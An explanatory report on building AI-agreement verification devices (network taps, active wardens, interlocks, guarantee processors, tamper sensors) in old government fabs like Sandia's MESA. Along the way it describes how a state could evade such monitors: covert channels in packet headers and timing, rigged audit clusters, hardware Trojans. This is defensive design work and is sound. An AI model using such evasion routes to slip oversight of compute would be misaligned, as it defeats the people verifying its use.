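# Making AI verification chips in national laboratory fabs

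## Why a weapons laboratory's chip fab matters to AI agreements

Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three laboratories responsible for the United States' nuclear weapons, runs its own chip factory, or fab, in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The fab is part of the MESA (Microsystems Engineering, Science and Applications) complex and makes electronics for warheads and for other systems in which a faulty or tampered-with part could do great harm. Its manufacturing processes are decades old by commercial standards. A few other governments control similar plants.

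AI verification researchers study how rival states could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. Many of their designs put small electronic devices in and around data centres to take fingerprints of network traffic, limit or block that traffic with interlocks, compare results, and detect tampering. Neither state would readily trust a device made by the other. A government with its own secure fab could make the devices itself, if a fab this old is good enough.

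### How a chip is made

Engineers first describe what a chip's circuit should do in a hardware description language, which reads much like a computer program. Software turns this description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them, and then into a layout, a very large file of polygons that gives the shape of every layer. According to HiPEAC, a European computing network, the owner of a design may give it to an outside design house for the layout, which then goes to a foundry, a fab that manufactures chips for others. Several organisations may therefore have held the design files before any chip is made.

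The foundry makes a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer. It projects light through a mask onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. It then etches the exposed pattern or implants impurities that change how the silicon conducts, and repeats the cycle with the next mask. At the end, the wafer holds a grid of identical circuits. A saw cuts the wafer into dies, packaging seals each die in a case with electrical contacts, and testers check that the finished chip does what its designers intended. Ordinary tests seldom show whether the chip does anything else, so they can miss a hardware Trojan, a malicious change made during design or manufacture.

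Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process, called a process node, with a length in nanometres (nm). The label is a trade name. Intel's "22 nm" process, for example, spaced its transistor gates 90 nm apart, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology*. A larger number still means an older process, with fewer and slower transistors in the same area. *Emerging Technology* counts any node of 28 nm or more as "legacy". Sandia's nodes are well above 100 nm, so they were already old when the 28 nm generation was new.

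Verification designs often involve two kinds of chip. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) has one purpose, which its masks fix permanently. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a grid of logic and switches that the buyer connects into a circuit by loading a file. An FPGA is larger, slower and uses more power than an ASIC with the same circuit made on the same node, but its buyer doesn't pay for masks and can correct a mistake in an afternoon. The verification researcher Naci Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, points to stock exchanges, where FPGA-based network taps (devices that copy the traffic on a data link) already handle links of 800 gigabits per second. FPGAs of that class come from modern commercial fabs. Nothing suggests that a fab like Sandia's could make comparable FPGAs, and an ASIC from an old node may well be slower than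 an FPGA from a new one.

### Why a government keeps an old fab

The first reason is radiation. A charged particle that crosses a transistor leaves a trail of charge that can flip a stored bit, and a large total dose changes the transistor's electrical behaviour until the circuit fails. Electronics in a nuclear weapon may have to survive the explosion of another nuclear weapon. Radiation-hardened chips, which keep working under such doses, need special design and processing, and very few customers want that much hardening.

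Sandia National Laboratories' *Microsystems & Engineering Sciences Applications (MESA)* (2012) says that some technologies required for national security "simply are not profitable for the private sector" because the lots are so small. A set of masks costs the same whether a fab prints ten wafers from it or ten thousand, so each wafer costs more when there are few customers. Sandia Lab News' *Pioneering trusted microelectronics for national security* (2025) adds that strict security requirements are another obstacle to commercial supply. It quotes the laboratory's director, Laura McGill, calling MESA the country's only source of trusted "strategic" radiation-hardened microelectronics. Sandia is describing its own importance in both publications, but the economics behind its claims are ordinary.

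The other reason is control over who handles the chip. The 2012 fact sheet lists counterfeits, theft of designs and Trojan horses among the dangers. It also records that MESA held a Defense Department accreditation (Category 1A) for trusted design and foundry services, which certifies that a supplier's people, site and handling are secure enough for sensitive chips. Sandia can also do every step itself. Sandia National Laboratories' *MESA* offers "trusted people and facilities" for design, layout, fabrication, packaging and test. In commercial production, the layout file and the wafers may pass through several companies in several countries.

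All this gives the United States good grounds for confidence in a Sandia chip, but it gives China none. To a Chinese official, the cleared staff and restricted access at an American weapons laboratory are strong reasons to suspect its chips. The fab can provide unilateral trust, meaning one party's confidence in a device, usually because that party made it. Mutual trust, where both parties have confidence in the same device, is much harder to achieve.

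### What an AI agreement would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a rule that states might adopt. Developers would have to test a new frontier model for how far it widens access to weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing the model at scale. Other rules might cap the size of training runs or forbid certain military uses. For each rule, inspectors would have to check much the same things. They would check that the models and outputs from declared large-scale computing were produced as claimed and have the properties the rule requires. They would also check that there is no undeclared large-scale computing, in known data centres or hidden ones. Verification devices help with everything except hidden data centres, which by definition have no devices in them.

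There are also ways to verify an agreement without such devices. Baker and colleagues describe six approaches. One relies on security features inside the AI chips, and two rely on separate equipment (network taps and analogue sensors such as power meters). The other three (whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence) need no new chips. These three are closer to ready, though nobody can say how well they would work against a determined state.

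The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires owners to switch off AI hardware if current methods cannot give enough assurance about how it is being used. Inspectors or other approved mechanisms must then continually verify that it stays off. Under a rule like this, working verification devices would let a country keep running its existing AI services.

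In the literature, the prover is the party that runs the AI hardware and must show that it is keeping the agreement, and the verifier is the party that checks the prover's claims. In a treaty between two powers, each state would be the prover at home and the verifier abroad. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which each party is a government colluding with all its domestic companies. He also assumes that the prover wants to run forbidden workloads undetected, and that the verifier wants to steal the prover's model weights, code and training data, which the monitoring equipment would give it a good way to do.

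Each side therefore has reason to distrust a monitor built by the other, since the prover could make it report whatever the prover likes and the verifier could make it leak secrets. Inspection cannot be relied on to find such tampering, because researchers have shown that a Trojan can be made just by altering impurities in the silicon, without adding any gates. Cankaya therefore lists any information-processing chip as "always untrusted, even if inspected" unless the party relying on it fabricated and assembled it at home.

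In several verification designs, each side checks the other with its own chips, so the two sides don't need a chip they both trust. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers placing two security processors beside an AI chip, each designed and manufactured by a different bloc. The device would lock down if their outputs disagreed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway for a data centre's outside links in which no processor needs the trust of both parties. Both schemes still require each party to have a source of chips that it trusts, which a national fab could provide.

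### Fingerprints, and the little that must be trusted

A hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint of data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns any file, of any size, into 64 characters. For the word "hello" they begin 2cf24dba; for "Hello", with a capital, they begin 185f8db3. Publicly known methods offer no practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint as a given one, so whoever hands over a hash has committed himself to the file without revealing it. (A single word is a bad secret, since anyone can hash the dictionary and look for a match. A long and unpredictable record does not have this weakness.)

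Suppose an AI data centre sends an answer to a customer. A tap on the outgoing link computes the answer's hash and sends it to the verifier, who stores it. Months later, the verifier picks that hash at random and demands the original answer. The prover delivers its stored copy to a sealed room in the data centre, where the verifier's own processor hashes the copy and compares the two hashes. If they match, the copy is the answer that crossed the link, and the verifier's equipment in the room can then check whether the rules allowed it.

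For the comparison to be sound, the tap's hashing circuit, the verifier's file of hashes and the processor in the sealed room had to work correctly. Together they formed the verifier's trusted computing base, which is the smallest set of hardware and software that must work correctly for a party's check to be sound. The prover's disks did not have to work correctly, because if a disk corrupts the answer, or an official swaps the answer for an innocent one, the hashes differ and the verifier notices. The AI chips that produced the answer, with their billions of transistors, did not have to be trustworthy either.

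The prover, by contrast, worries that the tap might send out more than hashes, so its trusted computing base differs from the verifier's. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a passive glass splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends to the verifier, and the prover recomputes the hashes on its own machines.

The verifier also needs to check only a small number of records. If the prover has misreported a fraction *p* of its records and the verifier challenges *k* records at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 challenges detect misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% confidence, however much traffic the data centre carries. Spread over a month, that is just over a hundred comparisons a day.

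### What old silicon might be good for

A fab like Sandia's cannot make an AI chip. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, has 80 billion transistors. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposed security block that would check a licence and count down a usage allowance. It needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, which is less than a two-millionth of the H100's total and about what chipmakers could fit on one die around 1980. If the security-critical part of a verification system is generally about this size, it may fit on a chip made with an old process.

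A small device may still need to be fast. The processor that compares two fingerprints in a sealed room can be slow, but a tap has to keep up with its link, and a single 100-gigabit link carries millions of packets a second. The tap also needs a transceiver to turn light into bits, which is itself a complicated piece of electronics. Whether a laboratory fab can make the chips is therefore likely to depend on the device.

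Making verification chips in a government fab may also be unnecessary. Cankaya wants a system that states could deploy within weeks or months. He holds that commodity parts would in principle be enough, except perhaps for the small controllers that supervise faster untrusted machines, which may need custom FPGAs. This is hard to reconcile with his own rule about home-made chips, since commodity electronics come from a supply chain spread over many countries. But a commercial plant on domestic soil would satisfy the rule as he states it, probably on a newer node. A government fab adds cleared staff and custody of every step, though it is reasonable to doubt whether these justify the slower chips and the wait.

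As of December 2026, no publicly known project has Sandia's fab making AI verification parts. Sandia News' *National Security*, a list of the laboratory's recent accomplishments, reports faster production at MESA and a $30 million photolithography initiative, but has no entry on AI agreements. Classified work could exist, which Sandia would not publicize. According to the National Academies, Sandia and the other nuclear weapons laboratories all help develop verification for arms control.

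Policy writers have come close to proposing that government laboratories make verification chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments promote research on chip monitoring, partly by directing their own research laboratories to work on it, and calls for mechanisms that get past the prototype stage and withstand attacks by states. Baker and colleagues list designing and manufacturing suitable network taps as an open problem, unless existing products turn out to work, and Ansari finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates a lead time of one to three years for adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing AI hardware. No prototype from a government fab is public, so these estimates can't be tested against one, and the case for using such a fab has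 to rely on published fab data and device designs.

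## What each verification device has to do

Before a fab can make a chip, its engineers need to know what data goes in and out, how fast, how much memory the chip needs, and whether anyone must be able to reprogram it later. For a verification chip, they also need to know who has to trust it, because that determines whose fab may make it. The published proposals cover these points unevenly and often in passing, but they contain enough numbers for a rough specification of six devices.

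### One request, from tap to audit

The most complete design is Cankaya's system, which needs no new parts inside the AI servers. It groups AI chips into pods, which can be as small as a few hundred chips, and lets each pod communicate with the outside only over monitored links. For example, if a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract, the request arrives over the pod's link, and the pod generates a summary and sends it back over the same link one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

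The summary leaves through a gateway that cleans up the packets' headers and timing. Each party supplies a random-number generator for the gateway and must trust its own. The tap then receives everything on the link, including the summary, file transfers, administrators' logins and other customers' answers. It hashes this stream in groups of packets, without identifying where one answer ends and the next begins. The verifier must trust both the hashing chip and the transceiver in front of it, which determines what bits the chip hashes.

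The hashes leave by optical fibre and pass through the splitter that lets the prover recheck them. Before they reach the verifier, a relay converts the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in the light's finer properties or its timing. The prover owns the relay and must trust it, but the verifier doesn't have to, because another splitter sends the relayed signal back to the verifier's own equipment for comparison with the original. The prover keeps the plaintext and writes a manifest, an index of which hashes belong to which request. The audit checks the manifest, so nobody has to trust it.

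When the verifier later challenges a hash that covers the contract summary, the challenge enters the sealed audit room through a data diode, a link that can physically carry signals in only one direction. The room holds at least three small computer clusters with identical inputs, including one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts, and one that a third party trusts. Each cluster reassembles the request and the summary from the packets, checks them against the hashes and the manifest, and runs the AI model again to see whether it produces the same summary. The cluster's owner may have no reason to trust the powerful AI chips needed to run the model, so a small processor that the owner does trust compares the summaries. Software then screens the workload against the agreement's rules. If the clusters agree, their verdict leaves through another relay. When nothing is wrong, the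 verdict may consist only of the challenged hashes.

An audit can also stop early. If the prover cannot produce data that match a hash, it has failed the audit. If the replay gives a different answer, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the parties have to investigate. They also investigate if the clusters' results differ, and no verdict leaves the room. A party could rig its cluster to fail, and each such failure would leak one bit of information to the verifier, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a tolerable rate of faults.

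### The hashing tap

Cankaya's note on network taps calculates how fast a tap has to be. A pod of 256 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, run the way the Chinese company DeepSeek has described, generates about 385,000 tokens a second. A chatbot service often sends each token in its own wrapper of text, about 250 bytes in all. At that size, the pod sends out about 96 megabytes, or 0.77 gigabits, a second, which a cheap network card can easily handle. A site with 200,000 GPUs has just under 800 such pods and sends out about 600 gigabits a second. The real mix of traffic at the edge of an AI data centre is not yet known, so Cankaya also estimates the cost of a version with a hundred times this capacity.

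The tap needs only simple logic to recognise and skip packet headers, hash the rest of each packet and sign the result. Cankaya favours fixed circuits without software, which would leave an attacker very little to exploit. A few kilobytes of memory should be enough, because the standard hash function SHA-3 has a working state of only 1,600 bits and an ordinary network packet carries at most 1,500 bytes.

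The speed requirement is harder to meet. Cankaya and colleagues cite a SHA-3 circuit that handles 34 gigabits a second on a 28 nm FPGA. Twelve copies would keep up with a 400-gigabit link and fill about 13% of a mid-range modern FPGA. A chip made on an older process would need more copies for the same link. But if the taps go on the pods rather than at the edge of the site, the chips could be much slower, because one copy of the cited circuit is 44 times as fast as a single pod requires.

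The parties also have to agree on how many packets go into each hash. With one 32-byte hash per token, a site of 100,000 GPUs would produce 200 petabytes of hashes a year. The verifier could also guess the tokens behind many of them, since a model has only about 200,000 possible tokens. One hash per hundred packets cuts the volume to 2 petabytes and makes guessing infeasible, but the audit room then has to replay more for every challenge.

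These figures are for pods that serve customers. Training a large model spreads the work over far more chips, so either the monitored perimeter has to enclose the whole cluster or taps have to go on the cluster's internal links. Cankaya expects taps on the links between AI chips to record only random samples of the traffic, because those links are so fast.

### The gateway

A sender could hide a message in its choice of packet header values or in the timing of its packets. Hashing the payloads does not prevent this. The Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues designed, therefore combines a tap with an "active warden", a device that takes in every packet and sends out a cleaned version. The warden sets unused header fields to zero and puts random numbers in those that must vary. It holds packets in a buffer and releases them on a fixed schedule.

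A party that picked the random numbers alone could use them as a code, so the prover and the verifier each supply a random number generator. Both generators commit to a value before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two values bit by bit, so neither party can steer the result. Each party can also check through optical splitters that the warden used the agreed numbers, so neither has to trust the warden.

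The warden must store a record of what it changed, or replies would not reach their destination. This takes about 200 bytes per connection, or 200 kilobytes for a thousand connections. The buffer needs more memory, since ten milliseconds of traffic fills 125 megabytes on a full 100-gigabit link and just under one megabyte at a pod's 0.77 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues expect to split the work among several devices, perhaps one per pod, which would also make each device far easier to build. The added delay matters little to customers, who already wait tens of milliseconds for each token.

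The gateway is further from a finished product than the tap. Cankaya and colleagues' simulation, written in Python, ran at 39 megabits a second. Researchers at Rice University built a much faster warden by reprogramming a commercial network switch. Cankaya thinks a treaty would need something more resistant to supply-chain attacks, such as a warden hardwired into an FPGA, and reports that nobody has made one.

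### The interlock, and how slow a link can be

The 2026 paper *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes an interlock that belongs to the verifier. All traffic from the prover's isolated computers passes through this device, which records commitments to the traffic in encrypted form and never handles readable data. The verifier then picks outputs at random and challenges the prover to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts those outputs well.

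Information theory can measure how well the permitted computation explains an output. If the computation assigns an output token the probability *p*, the token carries −log₂ *p* bits that the computation does not explain. For *p* = 0.99 this is 0.014 bits, and for *p* = 0.001 it is about 10 bits. The sum over all tokens is an upper limit on how much information about undeclared work the prover could have sent out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of replay on a model with 30 billion parameters, which cut the information that someone could hide in the model's outputs to less than 0.5% of the maximum.

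Cankaya and colleagues convert this half a percent to roughly 0.1 bits per token, which adds up to 40 megabits a second at a site with 200,000 busy GPUs. They consider it the largest remaining gap in their scheme. To close it, they favour exact replay, where the output must match to the last bit. This requires the prover to log everything that affects rounding in the arithmetic, such as the type of GPU, the software versions and the number of requests the GPU processed together.

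The interlock paper leaves open where the replay happens. The prover could run it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier could run it inside one that the prover controls. The prover could instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the computation was correct and reveals nothing else. Such proofs still take a very large amount of computation to produce for large models, but they would remove the need for trusted replay hardware and leave the interlock as the main trusted device.

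An interlock can also limit the speed of a link. Copies of a model on different servers must constantly exchange updates during training, but they exchange little data when they only serve customers. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, would take on the order of 100 gigabytes a second in and out of each node, while a node of 72 GPUs (a full rack of recent hardware) that only serves customers needs about 1.4 megabytes a second. The paper suggests a cap of 1 to 10 megabits a second between nodes for clusters that should only do inference.

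Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried the idea on two servers with two GPUs each. Training moved 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers. Text generation averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, and image generation, the most demanding inference task, peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. A hard limit of 1 megabyte a second would therefore have allowed the inference but kept the training from finishing in a reasonable time. A training method designed to communicate less still produced bursts of at least 150 megabytes a second. The test was very small and used small models, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that reinforcement learning or better low-communication methods might narrow the gap between training and inference traffic. Their monitor was also software running on the prover's machines, so the prover could falsify its readings. A treaty would need to enforce the limit in hardware that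 the verifier trusts.

A low cap makes the chip much easier to build. A simple SHA-256 circuit processes a 64-byte block in 64 clock cycles, or one byte per cycle. At 10 megabits a second it needs a clock of only 1.25 megahertz, a speed that home computers reached in the 1970s. At 400 gigabits a second it would need 50 gigahertz, so designers have to run many copies of the circuit in parallel. The cap simplifies the whole chip only if the link itself is slow, because an interlock that counts bytes on a 100-gigabit link still needs a 100-gigabit transceiver.

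If the cap covered everything that enters and leaves a rack, however, the operator would have to reorganise its traffic. By Cankaya's figures, 72 Hopper GPUs generate about 108,000 tokens a second. In their usual data wrappers, these tokens take up 217 megabits a second, far over the cap. At two bytes per token, the compression that Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume, they take up 1.7 megabits a second. The operator could strip off the wrappers inside the rack and put them back outside. Loading a new model is a bigger problem, since a terabyte takes nine days at 10 megabits a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing exceptions for rare bursts, or having a server that the verifier trusts check each model and then send it in at full speed.

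### The comparison processor

In the audit room, an AI chip that the verifier doesn't trust reruns the model, and a small processor that the verifier does trust checks the result. The AI chip receives the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer, so it can't copy that answer. Cankaya gives the small processor only simple jobs: comparing bits, keeping track of memory, reading file headers and checking that both parties have signed a program before anyone runs it. When the rules change, the programs on the larger machines change, but the processor can stay as it is.

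How much work each device does depends on how often the verifier samples. The monthly audit in the earlier example needs only about a hundred comparisons a day. Cankaya expects an agreement to screen millions of workloads daily, presumably across many sites. Even that rate is slow for electronics. A 1,000-token answer, including its wrappers, is 250 kilobytes, so a million answers a day come to about 23 megabits a second, and a processor that handles them one at a time needs less than a megabyte of memory. Comparing a model's internal values as well as its words would take more bandwidth and memory.

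Each party needs to trust only its own processor. Cankaya's system needs at least three processors per audit room, and they should come from different supply chains so that they don't share a weakness. The processor seems the best fit for a laboratory fab because it is the only part of his system that may need custom hardware.

### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a very different approach, called flexHEG, which puts the monitor next to the AI chip. A guarantee processor sits between the chip and the rest of the world, and a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the processor, the chip and the chip's memory. The processor can observe the chip's activity and sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than *X* operations", without revealing anything more about the model.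 It can also enforce rules. In one version, it blocks the AI chip unless the owner installs an authorised firmware update about every three months.

This chip is much bigger than a tap. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would like it to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell GPU. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, or about a billion per unit. A minimal version of the chip could use existing security-processor designs and would be far smaller, but it would still need a reliable clock, a random-number generator and encryption circuits. One promising place for the chip is the network card, which can carry 800 gigabits a second. This is a thousand times the traffic on the outside link of a whole 256-GPU pod, because the card also carries the data that AI chips exchange with each other.

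Trust is also harder to establish. In the basic flexHEG design both states must trust the same processor, so Petrie and colleagues want its design to be open source and its supply chain monitored to everyone's satisfaction. Cankaya thinks this is the wrong goal and recommends that researchers "strongly de-prioritize" processors meant to win the trust of two rivals. Pairing processors from rival makers, as described earlier, partly solves the problem, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a single compromised processor might then be able to sabotage use of the AI chip.

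In return, a flexHEG guarantee processor in a strong enough enclosure would keep enforcing the rules even after a state left the agreement, and the chip would be useless to anyone who broke in. A tap can only report what has happened, and a state that leaves can unplug it and keep using its AI chips. FlexHEG also relies less on sealing off an entire building, which Cankaya's system requires. Taps seem the better choice if the parties only want to detect violations, since they are simpler and need no mutual trust, but the parties need something like flexHEG if they want commitments that hold even when one of them no longer wants to comply.

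The tamper sensor comes in two main types. In a tamper-evident enclosure, it leaves a trace for inspectors to find, which Petrie and Aarne consider sufficient for verification. In a tamper-responsive enclosure, it immediately erases the secret keys and may also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. A responsive sensor probably needs a battery, because it has to work while the hardware is unplugged. It must also be separate from the guarantee processor, and no one must be able to trigger it remotely. Otherwise, a foreign power might be able to switch off a country's AI chips.

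The sensor's electronics only have to convert a physical disturbance into a signal and protect a key of a few hundred bits. Some designs derive the key from physical irregularities in the enclosure (a "physically unclonable function") instead of storing it, so that damage to the enclosure destroys the key. Much of the difficulty is mechanical, since the enclosure has to let out the heat of an AI chip and survive years of maintenance. Petrie and Aarne count four devices on the market with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, and say it is unclear how well any of them would resist an attack by a state. Cankaya expects that guards, cameras and inspections will remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

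An enclosure can surround one chip, a circuit board, a tray of several chips or a whole rack. A larger enclosure needs fewer sensors but makes repairs more awkward.

### Limits on cost and time

Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would accept 1 to 2% ordinarily, 5% if regulations required it and 20% if leaders strongly backed the scheme. These limits are tighter when more devices are needed. Cankaya values a 256-GPU pod at about $10 million, so 1% is $100,000, a generous budget for a tap and gateway on the pod's link. Divided among the individual GPUs, it is about $390 each, which would have to cover a guarantee processor, its enclosure and its sensor.

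The time limit is more of an obstacle for a laboratory fab. Designing and manufacturing a new chip takes longer than Cankaya's target of weeks or months, so a government would have to make the chips before reaching an agreement to use them. Building flexHEG into new AI chips would take longer still. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work until the new chips displace the old ones in frontier development. Fitting separate parts to existing AI chips would be faster.

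The table summarizes the requirements. Its memory figures for the tap, the interlock, the comparison processor and the tamper sensor are estimates, because the designers give none. The comparison processor's data rate is also an estimate.

| Device | Inputs and outputs | Data rate | Memory | Programmable? | Who must trust it | How many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing tap | Copy of a link's traffic in; signed hashes out | 0.77 Gb/s per 256-GPU pod; about 600 Gb/s for a 200,000-GPU site | A few kilobytes | No | Verifier | One per pod, or several at the site's edge |
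| Gateway | Packets and both parties' random numbers in; cleaned, evenly timed packets out | As for the tap, in both directions | About 1 MB per pod, or 125 MB per full 100 Gb/s link, plus 200 bytes per connection | Preferably not | Neither party; each trusts its own random-number generator and checks the output | One per pod, or several at the site's edge |
| Interlock | Encrypted traffic in; the same traffic and a record of commitments out | 1–10 Mb/s with a cap; otherwise the link's full speed | A few kilobytes | Only the speed limit | Verifier | One per rack or pod |
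| Comparison processor | Hashes, claimed answer and replayed answer in; match or mismatch out | About 23 Mb/s for a million answers a day | Under 1 MB | Hardly; the machines it supervises are | Each party trusts its own | At least three per audit room |
| Guarantee processor | AI chip's data and instructions in; signed statements and permission to run out | Up to 800 Gb/s | Not specified | Yes, by authorised update | Both parties | One per AI chip, or one for several |
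| Tamper sensor | Physical disturbance in; visible trace, alarm or key erasure out | Almost none | One key | No | Both parties | At least one per enclosure |

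## What the government-controlled fabs can make

MESA is the best documented of the plants that could make these devices for the United States. The government owns it, and a Honeywell subsidiary runs it for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the country's nuclear weapons. The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons* (2020) describes two main fabs with about 375 pieces of specialised equipment in total. One makes silicon chips, and the other works with compound semiconductors, materials such as gallium arsenide that combine two or more elements and can do some things better than silicon, such as emit light.

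### MESA's two fabs

Sandia has made its own chips for half a century. McCormick (2015), in *Nanodevices and Micro Technology*, dates its first radiation-hardening laboratory to 1972 and its first fab to 1976. By 1982, according to CPU Shack (2026), a site about the history of processors, Sandia was using 4-inch wafers and making features as small as 2 microns (2,000 nm). It used this line to make the chips for Galileo, NASA's probe to Jupiter. The project needed more than 50,000 chips, including backups and test parts. For the probe's processor, Sandia took the logic diagrams of a commercial design, RCA's 1802, and recreated it in its own radiation-hardened process. A verification programme would need similar work, since it would probably start from a published hashing circuit and remake it in a government-controlled fab.

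The present silicon fab dates from 1988 and was designed to last 25 years. NNSA now intends to keep it running until 2040. The fab makes all the radiation-hardened ASICs in current US nuclear weapons, using a 350 nm process that Sandia calls CMOS7. CMOS, or complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor, is the standard way to build digital circuits. Intel was making Pentium processors at about this feature size in 1995.

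CMOS7 uses 24 mask levels and has five layers of metal wiring, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Complementary Metal-Oxide Semiconductor (CMOS) 7 Radiation-Hardened Technology* (2023). Sandia says it keeps the 350 nm size because it suits analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying voltages. Larger transistors match each other more closely, tolerate higher voltages and leak less current. They can also better withstand shock and temperature changes. These properties help a tamper sensor, whose electronics are largely analogue and may have to run for years on a battery, but they do little for a hashing tap, which needs fast digital logic.

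The compound-semiconductor fab opened in 2006 and uses wafers 100 mm across. Sandia National Laboratories' *Fabrication, Testing and Validation Capabilities* lists lasers, light detectors, optical data links and radiation-hardened transistors among the devices Sandia has delivered. Sandia has also built optical parts on silicon. According to McCormick, these include a germanium light detector with a bandwidth of 45 gigahertz. A 100-gigabit link often divides its traffic among four channels of 25 gigabits a second, and this detector would be fast enough for one of them.

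Sandia could probably make the optical front end of a tap's transceiver, at least as a prototype. *Low Volume, High Mix R&D and High Reliability Production at Sandia* (List, 2022) names silicon photonics only as a potential future production line. The transceiver would also need fast electronics behind the detector to turn its signal into bits, and good optics would not make a 350 nm circuit faster.

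MESA also makes microelectromechanical systems (MEMS), which are tiny mechanical parts built from layers of silicon. Sandia and its partners have used them for accelerometers, pressure sensors and a microphone. An accelerometer could detect that someone has moved an enclosure, and a pressure sensor could detect a hole drilled in a sealed one. Sandia's chip designers list secure microprocessors and tamper-resistant circuits among their specialities, so a tamper sensor is close to work they already do, though it would be a new product for the factory. Of the 44 MESA products counted in *Microsystems Capabilities* (McCormick, 2020), 13 were CMOS7 chips and only one was a MEMS sensor.

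After packaging, staff test every chip. They run the chips under power to weed out those that would fail early, put them through temperature changes, and test them again. They also test a sample to destruction. Sandia set up its own low-volume packaging line to secure long-term access to trusted packaging, but List notes that outside suppliers can do these steps too. If the government wants every step done at Sandia, the contract for a verification chip would have to require it.

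### Bigger wafers, and a newer process on the way

Published descriptions of MESA give different wafer sizes because Sandia converted the line from 6-inch (150 mm) to 8-inch (200 mm) wafers. *Microelectronics Overview* (Sanchez and Molley, 2016) describes a 6-inch line that starts about 1,000 wafers a year and was expected to move to 8-inch wafers in 2018. *National security chip plant gets an upgrade* (Sandia National Laboratories, October 2019) reports that the conversion began in August 2018 and that all the equipment could now handle 8-inch wafers. Sandia had to modify or replace every machine that touches a wafer. To fit one larger machine, builders knocked down a wall, raised the ceiling and reinforced the floor.

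Engineers then had to tune hundreds of settings until the new machines produced the same chips as the old ones, and Sandia expected to finish requalifying the process in 2021. Sandia now describes the silicon fab as a 200 mm fab. Documents from before 2018 that give the wafer size as 6 inches were correct at the time.

Sandia switched to 8-inch wafers because equipment makers were withdrawing support for 6-inch machines and the larger size gave it a steadier supply of parts and service. It was not trying to increase output. Sandia National Laboratories' *MESA FY18 Accomplishments* (2018) lists "life of program wafer builds" among the work done before the changeover, which presumably means that Sandia made enough wafers in advance to last the weapon programmes that needed them. A government could stockpile verification chips in the same way, years before a treaty is in place.

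It is less clear whether MESA has a newer process in production. Sandia has been developing CMOS8, a 180 nm process, since at least 2016, and made its first CMOS8 FPGA in the 2018 fiscal year. *Sandia's Microelectronics Commons Partnerships and Capabilities* lists both 350 nm and 180 nm under the heading "CMOS Full Flow Production". But an undated Sandia news item puts CMOS8 at technology readiness level 5 and manufacturing readiness level 4. On the scales that US defence agencies normally use, these levels mean that the technology has worked in a realistic test environment and that its makers can produce it in a laboratory. Low-rate production usually starts only at manufacturing readiness level 8.

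Under the plan that GAO reviewed, Sandia would use CMOS8 to make parts for a weapon at the end of fiscal year 2027 (September 2027). Most likely, as of December 2026, Sandia can take a 180 nm wafer through the whole line but has not yet qualified the results for weapons, so its established production process is still CMOS7.

A verification chip might not have to wait for that qualification, because much of it concerns extreme radiation and decades of storage, which matter little in a data centre. NNSA expects CMOS8 chips to be about twice as fast as CMOS7 chips, and CMOS8 can produce radiation-hardened FPGAs, which CMOS7 cannot. These FPGAs would be far smaller and slower than the commercial ones in the earlier tap designs, but a government could still correct a mistake in one after manufacture.

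A successor to the 1988 building is much further off. In 2019, NNSA hoped to finish one in 2030 and start production by 2035. Exchange Monitor's *Infrastructure Initiatives* (2025) still listed a microelectronics facility at Sandia only as one of the agency's planned projects.

### Silicon on insulator, and what hardening is for

In an ordinary chip, the transistors sit directly in the silicon wafer. CMOS7 instead uses silicon-on-insulator (SOI) wafers, where the transistors sit in a thin film of silicon on top of an insulating layer of silicon dioxide. Charge that a particle leaves deep in an ordinary wafer can travel up to a transistor and flip a bit. In an SOI chip, the oxide layer blocks that charge, so the transistor collects only the charge left in the film.

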